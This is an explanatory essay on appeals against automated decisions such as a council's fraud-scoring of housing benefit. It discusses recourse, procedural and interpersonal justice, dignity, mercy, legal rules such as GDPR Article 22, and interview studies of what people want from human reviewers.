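# Dignity and compassion in human review of automated decisions

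## Appeals against automated decisions, and what dignity and compassion mean in them

An appeal against an automated decision is a request to review and change a decision made wholly or largely by software. Banks, employers, insurers, welfare offices and social media companies make such decisions, using software that ranges from a short list of fixed rules to machine-learning models trained on past cases. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the reviewer is the human or machine that decides the appeal. Many decision subjects ask for a human reviewer, and many say they want this person to treat them with dignity and compassion. They may mean exactly that, but they may also expect a person to be easier to sway than a program, or better at spotting the program's mistakes. These wishes are hard to tell apart because a single human reviewer could satisfy all of them.

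### From a score to a stopped payment

A hypothetical tenant receives housing benefit, a payment from her local council towards the rent. Every month the council's software compares her claim with payroll and bank records and calculates a fraud-risk score. In June her score is 0.82, above the council's limit of 0.70, so the software stops the payment without any official having looked at her claim.

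*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the simple arithmetic behind such a decision for cases like loans and exam cheating. The council wants to know whether the tenant is committing fraud, which it cannot observe. Let y be 1 if she is and 0 if she is not. The council has recorded facts about her, x̃, and a model, p̂, which uses them to estimate the probability that y = 1. The council also picks a threshold, τ, and the software stops the payment if p̂(x̃) > τ. Picking τ is an ethical choice, since a lower threshold catches more fraud and accuses more honest people.

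A decision of this kind can go wrong in several ways. The recorded facts may be false or out of date. The model may estimate the probability badly, and sometimes several equally well-supported models give different results for the same person, which Freiesleben and colleagues call predictive multiplicity. Even if the data and the model are both perfect, a true fraud probability of 0.82 among people with the tenant's recorded features means that about 18 in every 100 of them are honest, and the software stops payments to all 100. Running the software again on the same features will never identify those 18, but evidence from outside the record could, such as hospital papers for the weeks when the tenant was supposedly at work. So apart from courtesy, a reason to hear people out is that they know things the software was never given.

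### Notice and the right to appeal

To appeal, the tenant must first learn that there is a decision and roughly what it was based on. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on this in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a system for automated decision-making (ADM) can fall under the guidance even if it doesn't use AI. The tests are whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and whether any human had a meaningful part in it. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) lists three times when an organisation must tell people about such decisions: when it collects their data, when they ask to see the data, and when it makes the decision.

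The notice of the decision has to be specific to the person. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it should cover the factors that counted and any data from outside organisations that influenced the result, and it must explain how to challenge the decision. The person can then give their view, ask for a human to look at the case and contest the outcome, often all in one letter. The organisation has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. If the notice mentions wages from a cleaning job, for example, a tenant can reply that she left the job in March, which she would not know to do if it mentioned only "risk indicators".

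Notices often fall short of this. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on American states that failed to tell people of a decision, explained it inadequately or did not say how to appeal. They also describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar measure. Many of the 230 had trouble with the process, and often the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal.

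In the European Union, the central text is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22(3) requires the controller, the organisation that determines how the data are used, to offer people three things as a minimum: a human who steps in, a chance to give their own side, and a way to challenge the result. This applies to decisions based on a contract or explicit consent. A benefits decision would usually be based on legislation instead, and Article 22(2)(b) requires only that the legislation contain "suitable measures" of protection, without listing them. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, is broader and calls for human intervention "in any case", but a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no right by itself.

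The GDPR's text may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise dropped a plan to weaken Article 22. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

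Courts and regulators have had to work out how much the human who intervenes must do. But the wording of Article 22(3) alone sets no standard for how that person treats the people affected. An official who reads the tenant's letter, checks the record, changes nothing and tells her so in one rude line has arguably given her everything the paragraph lists.

### Appeal and recourse

Computer scientists have paid more attention to a different remedy they call recourse, which means telling people what they could change about their own situation to get a better result next time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) divides recourse into an explanation of why the person was refused and a recommendation on how to succeed in future.

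Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, give an example from university admissions. Software admits an applicant if

0.5 × (SAT score ÷ 1500) + 0.5 × (grade average ÷ 3) ≥ 1.

A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 scores 0.9 and is rejected. She could reach the 1 needed for admission by retaking the test and getting 1500, or by raising her grade average to 3.6. A list of such changes is recourse. But if she had actually scored 1500 and someone had typed 1200, she would not need to change anything about herself, only to have the university correct its record. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reserve the word appeal for this. They suggest that a refusal notice should describe a profile that would have succeeded, tell the applicant which office to contact if she thinks it already describes her, and otherwise give her a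 deadline for making the changes.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims at a past one. An organisation that offers recourse treats its decision as sound, whereas a person who contests it suspects that it is wrong and, as Huang and Grote point out, has to find the error herself. Contestability, the property of a decision process that lets those affected challenge it, therefore takes more than a good explanation. Lyons and colleagues add that there must be a channel for the challenge and a procedure for reviewing it.

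Recourse also matters to dignity. On the Kantian view that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on, human dignity lies in the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and people cannot plan around decisions they cannot understand or reverse. A well-written automatic letter could serve dignity in this sense without any human contact. It could also do harm if its advice is technically correct yet far too burdensome to follow. Such advice implies that people who do not follow it have only themselves to blame, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano doubt that giving it is humane.

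An appeal in the everyday sense can concern more than faulty data. The tenant might admit that she earned the wages and failed to report them, but ask the council to be lenient because she is about to lose her home. She is not disputing any facts or asking how to do better next year. Definitions of an appeal that focus on error largely exclude this kind of request, even though it is where compassion matters most.

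### Four kinds of justice

Psychologists who study fairness at work and in court now typically divide it into four kinds, as Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) do. Distributive justice is the fairness of the result. The council violates it if it stops the tenant's benefit but keeps paying a neighbour in identical circumstances. Procedural justice is the fairness of how the decision was made, including whether the process is consistent, accurate and unbiased, and whether it gives people a voice, meaning a chance to put their side to whoever decides. The council violates it by relying on payroll data it knows to be months old, even if its guess about the tenant turns out to be right.

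Interpersonal justice concerns the politeness, respect and dignity with which people are treated during the process. An official who calls the tenant a scrounger violates it, whatever the decision. Informational justice concerns the honesty and adequacy of the reasons people get, and the letter about "risk indicators" fails to provide it. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) uses "interactional" for what others call "interpersonal", and some researchers use "interactional" for interpersonal and informational justice together.

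People's judgments of the four kinds of justice overlap. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a statistical synthesis of 183 studies, found them moderately to highly correlated, although each still helped to explain how fair people judged their treatment to be. Binns and colleagues describe one possible reason, which is that a thorough explanation helps people judge the procedure, and people who find the procedure fair are more inclined to accept the result. It is therefore hard to tell from a single rating of "fairness" which kind a person had in mind. The evidence a study provides also depends on what the researchers varied. In their own experiments, Binns and colleagues varied the style of explanation that came with an algorithm's decision, which provides evidence about informational justice but hardly any about whether people want a human to decide or want the decider to be respectful.

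### Dignity, compassion, empathy and mercy

Dignity is a person's standing as someone owed respect. In an appeal, treating the tenant with dignity means dealing with her as a person rather than as a case or a number, by using her name, listening to her answers, and assuming that she can follow the reasons. This takes the council little effort and does not commit it to any particular result.

Compassion is concern for someone's hardship together with a readiness to act on it. Empathy is understanding or sharing another's feelings, and it can occur without that readiness. A good fraud investigator, for example, may need a lot of empathy to guess where a frightened claimant would hide her earnings. An official with little sense of what a tenant is going through may still notice that her rent is due on Friday and move her file to the top of the pile. That is closer to compassion than a sympathetic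 refusal would be.

Mercy is narrower still. An official shows mercy by treating someone less harshly than the rules allow, which presupposes that the case against her is sound. If the payroll entry is false, restoring the tenant's benefit corrects an error, and calling it mercy would insult her.

An official can show either respect or compassion without the other. One official might greet a tenant properly, listen until she has finished, explain the rule carefully and refuse her without considering how she will pay her rent. Another might pat her hand, say that nobody expects a woman like her to cope with forms, and give her the money. The second official's kindness demeans her, and she may well leave angrier than if the first had refused her, even though she is better off.

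### The tenant's appeal, handled in four ways

The wages that raised the tenant's score come from a cleaning job. Suppose either that the record is wrong, because she left in March and the employer went on reporting her, or that it is right, and she failed to declare the job while her daughter was in hospital. The council could handle her appeal in any of these ways:

- **The rerun.** The software scores the claim again. With the same model and the same data the score is 0.82 again. It falls only if somebody has corrected the payroll entry in the meantime.
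- **The file check.** An official compares the payroll entry with the bank statements on file, sees whether any wages arrived after March, and can restore the payment. The official never speaks to the tenant, and the appeal form has no space for a statement. (If it had one, and the official read it, she would have had some voice.)
- **The hearing without discretion.** An official meets her, listens, and explains the decision respectfully. The official can correct the record, with the help of papers that she brings, but once the facts are settled the rule dictates the result. If the wages were real, the payment stays stopped.
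- **The hearing with discretion.** The official is just as courteous, and the rules also allow her hardship to count. The council might keep paying the rent while she repays what she owes in instalments.

| | Correction | Voice | Respect | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only if the data have changed | No | At most a polite letter | No |
| File check | Errors that the file reveals | No | At most a polite letter | No |
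| Hearing without discretion | Also errors that she can point out | Yes | Yes | Concern, but no power to act on it in the decision |
| Hearing with discretion | Also errors that she can point out | Yes | Yes | Possible, though the official may still refuse |

Replacing the rerun with the file check changes who decides but not much about how the tenant is treated. Most experiments on automated decisions make this kind of comparison between a human and a machine, which reveals little about what a respectful hearing would add. The tenant's treatment changes between the file check and the hearing without discretion, and a human decides in both.

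Even there the tenant's preference would be ambiguous. She might want the hearing because it shows that she counts (the standing account), because she can bring documents missing from the file (the error-correction account), or because she hopes to persuade the official (the control account). If the wages were real, she also has reason to prefer an official with discretion, who might let her keep her flat. To find out whether she values compassion apart from its effect on the outcome, a researcher would have to hold her chances of winning constant and vary only how the official treats her.

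## Theories of why treatment by a person matters

Psychologists and lawyers were studying why people want a hearing long before software made decisions about benefits. One explanation, the control account, goes back to *Procedural Justice* (1975), in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker reported experiments on ways of settling disputes. They distinguished decision control, the power to settle the result, from process control, the power to choose what evidence and arguments the decider hears. In an American court, the judge or jury has decision control, while the parties, through their lawyers, have much of the process control. Participants tended to find this arrangement fairer than one in which the judge also ran the investigation. According to Thibaut and Walker, people who must leave the decision to somebody else value process control because they can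 still use it to influence the result.

Thibaut and Walker later sorted disputes by what is at stake, a taxonomy that Sevier (2020) reviews in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*. If the tenant and the council disagree about whether she worked in May, both should want whichever procedure finds the fact most reliably, even one that an expert runs alone. If they disagree about how fast she should repay what she owes, no fact settles the matter, and she has more reason to want to present her circumstances herself. In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, gave a political reason for asking people about such preferences. They thought a democracy could not identify acceptable procedures without considering how the participants see them.

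Under the error-correction account, people want a hearing because it catches mistakes. American courts have often explained procedural rights this way. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, quotes a 1979 Supreme Court opinion which says that the purpose of legal process in fact-finding is "to minimize the risk of erroneous decisions". In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal likewise included accuracy and the chance to correct bad decisions in a list of rules by which people judge procedures.

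The two accounts overlap, since a tenant who brings proof that she left her job influences the result by correcting an error. But if an auditor checks every stopped claim, phones the employers and corrects the wrong records without ever contacting the tenants, that should satisfy people who only want fewer mistakes and disappoint those who want to influence the result.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed the standing account in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). On their view, people take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group it represents. A tenant whose council ignores her learns that she is not a full member of the community, even if she gets the rent she wanted. In 1992 Tyler and Lind named three things that people look for, which Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000), in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, list as neutrality, trustworthiness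 and respect for their rights. They also point out that authorities can seldom give all sides the results they want, so they must rely partly on how they treat people to keep them willing to accept decisions. Good treatment in this sense includes more than courtesy. A program might seem neutral, for instance, without giving people the sense that somebody means well by them.

In a 1986 paper on what they called interactional justice, Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that people judge how someone treats them separately from the procedure that person is carrying out. Their examples came from recruitment, where job applicants cared whether recruiters told them the truth, treated them with respect, avoided improper questions and justified the decision. A recruiter can follow a flawless procedure and still ask an applicant whether she plans to have children. If a company replaces this recruiter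 with a program that only scores application forms, it prevents such insults but also removes the recruiter's chance to treat applicants kindly.

### Voice after the decision

The best-known attempt to separate control from standing is an experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set a target for how much of a task students should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to make a difference, and some not at all. The students also received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

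Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke only afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than those who never spoke did. Relevant information also raised the ratings. The students' sense of control statistically explained only part of the effect of speaking.

Speaking early had more effect than speaking late, so control mattered. But control alone does not easily explain why the students who spoke late still thought better of the procedure. A human set the target in every condition, so the experiment provides evidence about how people are treated but little evidence about who should decide. The stakes were also low. A tenant who has just lost her rent money might feel insulted if an official asked for her views when they could no longer change anything.

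*Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reported a different result from a survey of 157 production workers about how their company set budgets. Voice was associated with higher fairness ratings through the control it gave workers, and the researchers could not confirm that expressing one's views had any further effect. The survey is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, because nobody assigned the workers more or less voice. But it concerned real budgets, and people may care more about influence when the result affects their own lives.

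### What the accounts predict

The three accounts make different predictions about how much a decision subject will want a hearing with a human reviewer if conditions change. The software might improve and make fewer errors. The decision might already be final, so that voice cannot change the result. Or the reviewer might correct any false fact but never give way to pleading or pressure, the kind of influence that matters in the control account.

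| | Errors grow rarer | Voice cannot change the result | Reviewer cannot be influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control account | Little change, because people with a weak case still want to sway the result | The hearing loses its value | The hearing loses most of its value |
| Error-correction account | The wish for a hearing weakens | The hearing loses its value | The hearing keeps its value if there may be errors |
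| Standing account | Little change | The hearing keeps some value if someone sincerely listens | The hearing keeps its value if the reviewer listens |

Each condition tests a prediction that only one account makes. The error-correction account predicts a clear drop when errors become rarer. The standing account predicts that a hearing is worth having even if it has no effect. The control account predicts a drop when the reviewer remains accurate but can no longer be persuaded. A 2026 hiring experiment tested the accounts against one another.

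The predictions are less clear-cut in practice. People may not believe that a decision is final, and a reviewer who never changes a decision may seem not to be listening, which would offend people who care about standing. Two laboratory studies in *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found that people's motivation to speak up varied with the characteristics of the authority they would address. This finding is compatible with all three accounts until we know which characteristics matter.

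Some of the preference for humans may have other causes. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews research on people who prefer human judgment even where algorithms generally do better. It lists a desire for agency, which resembles the control account; a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by algorithms, which may include a feeling of disrespect; and a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm does not, which is close to the error-correction account. But people also forgive an algorithm's error less readily than a human's, and they often don't know why algorithms perform well. A preference that comes from these last two causes could fade as people learn more, and it would be a poor guide to what a council owes its tenants.

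### Respect as recognition of a person

A wish can be widespread and still be a weak reason for changing an institution. Philosophers and legal scholars have asked whether people are right to want a human reviewer, and the most direct argument that they are right starts from respect:

1. The tenant has a standing that others must acknowledge when they do something that could cost her her home.
2. To acknowledge it, someone has to consider her as a particular person and answer her reasons.
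3. A scoring program compares her recorded features with other people's and does neither.
4. So some person must consider her case.

The second premise draws on one of two ideas of dignity that Cen and Raghavan (2022) describe in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. Inherent dignity, which they trace to Kant, belongs to every human being whether or not anyone acknowledges it, and lawyers usually connect it with freedom from interference. Recognition dignity depends on others showing esteem for the person as a particular individual. Huq cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's related idea that people need to explain and justify what they have done, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth. De Groot (2019) holds in *AI-infused decisions* that dignity is also mutual, so an official who treats a claimant shabbily loses some of their own dignity.

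The argument above asks for something fairly definite, a person who considers the tenant's reasons and answers them. It therefore survives the familiar complaint that "dignity" is too vague to support any such conclusion, though it has weaknesses of other kinds. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, call human dignity the most central fundamental right, yet use it as an example of a value whose meaning regulators dispute. Huq mentions a 2011 survey that found five senses of the word in Supreme Court opinions, and declines to rely on dignity until a fuller theory gives it content.

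Huq disputes the assumption that people feel more respected when dealing with a human than with a machine. In a busy court or welfare office, an official may rank a person in minutes. The person has to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her or be prejudiced against her, possibly while others watch. Huq thinks an impersonal decision, which involves no judgment of anyone's character, might often protect dignity better. He offers this as a plausible assumption and cites no measurements, but the harsh treatment of people by officials in real benefit schemes gives it some support.

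A defender of human review can answer that contempt hurts because it comes from somebody whose regard matters, and that people do not feel despised by a machine. If so, the tenant has more to gain from a decent official than from any program, but also more to lose from a bad one. Her best choice then depends on what kind of official she is likely to get. The argument from respect supports a right to decent treatment by a person, and a council does not meet that right just by providing a human reviewer.

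Respect may also come from an institution's rules, without personal contact. A council could forbid its software to stop a payment until the claimant has had two weeks to reply. It could also require letters to list the disputed wages, and keep paying rent during an appeal. The people who wrote such rules would have been taking tenants seriously, though in advance and at a distance. Huq makes a similar point about reasons. Designers choose what a program should predict, which features it uses and how to train it, so human judgment has gone into a decision long before the tenant's file arrives.

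Rules like these would probably help most tenants more than a sympathetic person on the telephone would. But the rules are meant for tenants in general, and premise 2 requires attention to this tenant. When she writes that the employer has confused her with her sister, a good rule can guarantee that somebody reads the letter, but it cannot provide in advance for what the letter will say. A person can respond to the unexpected part. It is less clear that the response must come from a human now than when the program only produced a simple score, since a language model can also read and answer such a letter. A defender of premise 4 would have to hold that only a person can take a claimant seriously, however apt the model's reply.

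### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan build a more exact claim on recognition dignity. They start from the fact that developers usually train and evaluate data-driven rules on averages, so that a rule with high accuracy can be quite wrong about a given person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every data-driven rule has exceptions, people whom it does not fit through no fault of their own.
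2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who they are, or the designers would have corrected the rule for them.
3. To harm someone seriously without taking care to rule out that she is an exception is to fail to respect her as an individual.
4. So a decision-maker may not presume that the rule fits her, and must take more care the greater the harm.

Exceptions arise in several ways. A kind of case may be rare in the training data, or the model may be too simple to capture it. The population may differ from the one in the training data, as when an agency applies a model built on American criminal records in Britain. The inputs may also omit the fact that sets a person apart. Human deciders have blind spots too, but these vary between employers, so an applicant whom one overlooks may appeal to another. If all the employers buy the same hiring software, it can reject the same person everywhere.

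The care that Cen and Raghavan require means that the decision-maker must assess the harm, how well the rule accounts for the individual's circumstances, and how much uncertainty remains. More information reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough, but it cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and from things that have not happened yet. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule for deciding at birth whether to lock a child up for life to prevent a future murder. Even if the rule used every fact available that day, far too much would remain unknown to justify the harm.

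The US Supreme Court reached a comparable conclusion about the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), it rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), it extended the requirement of individual consideration to life sentences without parole for juveniles. Neither decision entitles an offender to a lighter sentence after that consideration.

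This right differs from a right to have mistakes corrected. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have turned up for trial, so the defendant cannot prove that the refusal was a mistake. But the defendant may be able to show that the judge relied on a rule unfit for so serious a decision. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of deciding a prison sentence by coin flip, which would wrong even the people for whom the coin gave the right result. They also answer the worry that everyone will claim to be an exception. A person who dislikes the result has to show that the decision-maker neglected harm, individual circumstances or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that a change would have cost too much or hurt others disproportionately, and the person can then propose a better procedure that avoids those problems.

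The score implies an 18% chance that the tenant is honest, and she could lose her home. Under Cen and Raghavan's duty, the council would have to look more closely before it stopped the rent, but not necessarily by using a human, because they apply the duty both to machines and to people with machine help. They thought people were better at taking in new kinds of information, since most data-driven rules have a fixed set of inputs. That is truer of the scoring models of 2022 than of current systems that read free text. Their argument is mainly about how carefully a case is considered, and only incidentally about who considers it.

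### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq opposes a general right to human review, mainly because it may produce more errors than it removes. Huq acknowledges the force of the opposing case with the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, which kept her from getting federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq then considers what would happen if everyone could demand such a review. People with money and education may be more likely to appeal than people with good cases. Some applicants whom the machine rightly refused, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will lie convincingly, and reviewers will believe them. Studies of probation officers found that overriding a statistical risk assessment made predictions less accurate overall.

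In an invented example, suppose that the 100 people with a true fraud probability of 0.82, of whom 18 are honest, all appeal. The reviewers believe 12 of the 18 honest people, but also 15 of the 82 who are committing fraud. The software alone made 18 errors. After the appeals, 6 honest people are still without their rent and 15 fraudulent claims are being paid again, so the appeals did harm if judged by the number of errors, which rose to 21.

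But the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. Let a wrongly stopped payment be w times as harmful as a wrongly continued one. The harm is 18w before the appeals and 6w + 15 afterwards, so the appeals reduce harm if w is greater than 1.25. If the council set its limit to minimise expected harm, it stops a payment when the expected harm of stopping, (1 − p)w, is smaller than the expected harm of paying, p. That happens when p is above w ÷ (1 + w), so a limit of 0.70 implies that w is about 2.3. With that value, the appeals reduce the harm from 42 units to 29, leaving aside what they cost to run. Huq is right that human review can add errors and that a reversed refusal may take money from someone needier. Whether review is worth having depends on how well the reviewers sort the cases and on how much worse it is to leave an honest person without rent than to continue a payment wrongly.

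The studies of overrides may also be a poor guide to an appeal about a payroll entry. A probation officer who overrides a score is making a different prediction about what someone will do, while an official who finds out that the tenant left her job in March is checking a record and has evidence the software lacked.

Huq considers a narrower right under which only people whose scores were just over the limit could appeal. This would save money and direct reviewers to the cases where the software's result was least certain. But a false record can push an honest person's score well past the limit, so the people with the plainest errors might have no appeal at all. Huq is sceptical of the narrower right too, partly because the law often lists in advance which facts count. If undeclared wages end a benefit, a tenant who explains that her daughter was in hospital will still lose it, and a hearing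 would only give her false hope.

Huq's remedy is a better system for everyone, based on a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which audits and tests would secure more reliably than individual complaints. Someone who corrects one tenant's record may leave in place the faulty data feed that misfiled hundreds. This supports audits more strongly than it counts against appeals, because appeals can show auditors where to look and the tenant needs her rent money before the audit is finished. Cen and Raghavan would add that calibration is also a property of groups, and that the right to be an exception is meant to protect people for whom even a perfectly calibrated score is wrong.

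Huq's critique does little to undermine the standing account as a description of people's psychology. Huq grants that people may feel a raw need to deal with a human, but suspects that this need resembles an aesthetic preference that today's children may not share. A preference that might change is a weak basis for a legal right, but it could still be a good reason for a council to offer something its present tenants value, if the cost is modest.

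### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on grounds that do not depend on its accuracy. They hold that judgment in a democracy should be a form of self-rule, in which the person judging could also be the one judged. Such a person decides with the thought that they might have been in the other's place. A machine could not be in that place, because it cannot go to prison or lose its home. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that some judgments should stay with people, and in their later work they say this would hold even if machines' decisions had better consequences by every measure.

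Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror is an ordinary citizen who might later be a defendant, and who will go on living under the law that the verdict applies. They claim that this is among the best reasons for keeping juries, though not that it is why juries arose. They suggest that robots could replace human jurors once there are robot defendants.

The argument fits a benefits office less well than a jury. The official who hears the tenant's appeal could in principle lose a job and need help with the rent, but may own a house and expect a pension. A panel that included former claimants would come closer to the ideal. The argument also gives a reason to care about who decides, but not about how kindly they treat people, because a brusque juror is as vulnerable to judgment as a gentle one.

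Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends. Making human judges subject to the law they apply may be the only way to reach those ends, but there may be other ways with AI judges. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being careless with other people's lives, a legislature might strictly limit what the machine can impose and require the officials who run it to answer for the results. The machine itself would then not need to be subject to the law it applies.

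Meeting this objection requires naming a purpose that a machine could not serve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) name mercy in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. Much of the case for role-reversible judgment therefore depends on the case for mercy.

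### Mercy and equal treatment

People write general rules with typical cases in mind, so sooner or later a rule will be too harsh on somebody. An official who feels compassion may notice this and want to remedy it. If only people can respond in that way, some of them need the discretion to relax the rules.

The philosophical paper *Mercy* discusses Jones, an American drug offender whose life sentence President Obama cut in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. Obama accepted that such offenders deserved punishment, but thought that the law had punished them too harshly and that it was his responsibility to correct this. A council that lets a tenant repay in instalments does something similar on a small scale.

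How far this excludes machines depends on what mercy is. UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, claims more cautiously than the 2023 article that mercy will be far harder to automate than justice, because mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. Software could waive one debt in ten, and a tenant whose debt was waived might not care whether this was mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably deny that it was, since the software does not know what it would be like to owe the money.

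The standard objection to mercy is that it treats people unequally. Two tenants may owe the same amount for the same reason, but only the one who meets a lenient official keeps her flat. *Mercy in Context* (2024) cites critics in criminal law, including Jeffrie Murphy, who calls mercy a vice born of "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel, who thinks it breaks faith with both victim and offender. Tuckness and Parrish (2014) argue that for centuries Western writers did not think mercy necessarily contradicted justice, and that Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality led people to see the two as opposed.

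Discretion that lets judges show compassion also leaves room for severity and prejudice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court stopped treating the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, as binding on judges. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled, so that a defendant could get six months more for drawing a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concludes that empathy is no substitute for policy, and gives Britain's National Health Service as an example of a state organising compassion for everybody.

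Defenders can reply that leniency need not be arbitrary. Obama granted clemency to dozens of other non-violent drug offenders on the same day as Jones, for the same reason. If the council spares one tenant because her child was in hospital, it can spare every tenant in that position. But then it can write the exception into its rules, and software can apply it. A merciful official seems to be needed only when no reason for the mercy can be stated, and mercy of that kind seems unfair.

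The best solution starts from the fact that someone has to discover a reason for an exception before a rule can include it. The council's rule-makers may never have thought of a parent who misses a reporting deadline while spending six weeks on a hospital ward. An official with discretion can recognise the hardship, act on it and record why, so that the next parent can rely on the decision. Some inequality remains, because the first family needed luck and others never asked, but it is smaller than the inequality between tenants of kind and unkind officials who keep no record of their reasons.

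Huq also objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope for it cannot support a right to a human decision. The premise is true, but people can have a right to ask for something they have no right to receive. A prisoner, for example, may petition for a pardon that the president is free to refuse. On this view, the tenant would be entitled to have someone with the power to grant her request read it, but the council could still refuse.

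## Interviews: what people say they want from a human reviewer

Researchers have mostly tried to find out what council tenants want by asking. In the earliest studies, people reacted to decisions made by software, so their answers are mainly about who decides. In later interviews, people also described how a reviewer should treat them, and some of them had already dealt with officials over their own homes.

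### Early studies: the missing human touch

For the laboratory part of their 2018 study, Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city. The participants read 15 fictional cases in which a computer refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze their bank account, or took them off an overbooked flight. They thought aloud while rating each decision.

Many participants reacted immediately to a machine making the decision. One, who read about an employee whom software had turned down for promotion, said sarcastically, "This really makes you feel like a valued employee!" Another complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". A participant called the computer "rude" and found its precise cut-offs "mean" because they seemed arbitrary.

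The study's title comes from a participant who said that a decision about a man was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". The participant also said the system had ignored the man's actual ability and success, so the complaint was about accuracy as well as dignity, and better data might resolve the part about accuracy. Others objected to judging one customer by what a similar customer had done. In an online follow-up, 65 people compared several explanations of the same refusal. They tended to think worse of the decision when the explanation cited a similar past customer than when it listed what the person would have had to change. The style of explanation made little difference to another 325 people, who each saw only one style.

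Some of the 19 participants did not object to the machine. One agreed with refusing a loan to somebody who had failed to pay off earlier debts. Another doubted that anyone could judge a computer morally, since "if you tell it to do something [...] it just does it". An automatic refusal would presumably not insult this participant, but it might insult the one who called the computer rude.

The cases were about strangers who could not appeal. Binns and colleagues had also planned to ask about interpersonal justice, but dropped the questions when people in a trial run found them hard to apply to a computer. The interviews therefore show that people missed a human touch, but not what they wanted a human to do.

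For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held five workshops of 12 people each in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States in late 2019. After an hour's introduction to AI, the participants discussed software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or recognising faces for the police. In each case they had to choose between three systems that were right 75%, 85% or 95% of the time. The more accurate systems offered less explanation or, for the police software, less opportunity for appeals and outside checks.

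The paper's title quotes a Finnish participant who feared that AI would become too intelligent and lose "the humane aspect". Another Finn wanted "someone who explains it empathically, not just the machine, which says 'You're bad'". Some participants felt that leaving humans out of a decision devalued the person it was about. A British participant said a robot would have to adopt "some human features of empathy and compassion", which suggests this person cared more about those qualities than about whether the reviewer was human.

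People also wanted somebody they could bargain with. A participant who worked in social housing thought that a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but that a human should deal with anyone who began, "I can't pay my rent because ..." Such a tenant needs what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask for a different decision because of, for example, a catastrophe or a personal relationship, even though the data are accurate and the decision follows the rules. The tenant who failed to report her wages while her daughter was in hospital would be asking for this.

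Several participants openly wanted to influence the result. Two Americans pointed out that someone who rings a credit card company at 11 o'clock and again at one may get two different answers. They saw this as an advantage because it gives the caller a second chance. Another American chose the least accurate of the police systems, partly because people would not trust its matches enough to use them as evidence. Another participant was nostalgic for the Old West banker who would say, "I trust you, I know your family". A stranger in town would have had less reason to like this system, and Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that institutions automate decisions partly to remove such favouritism.

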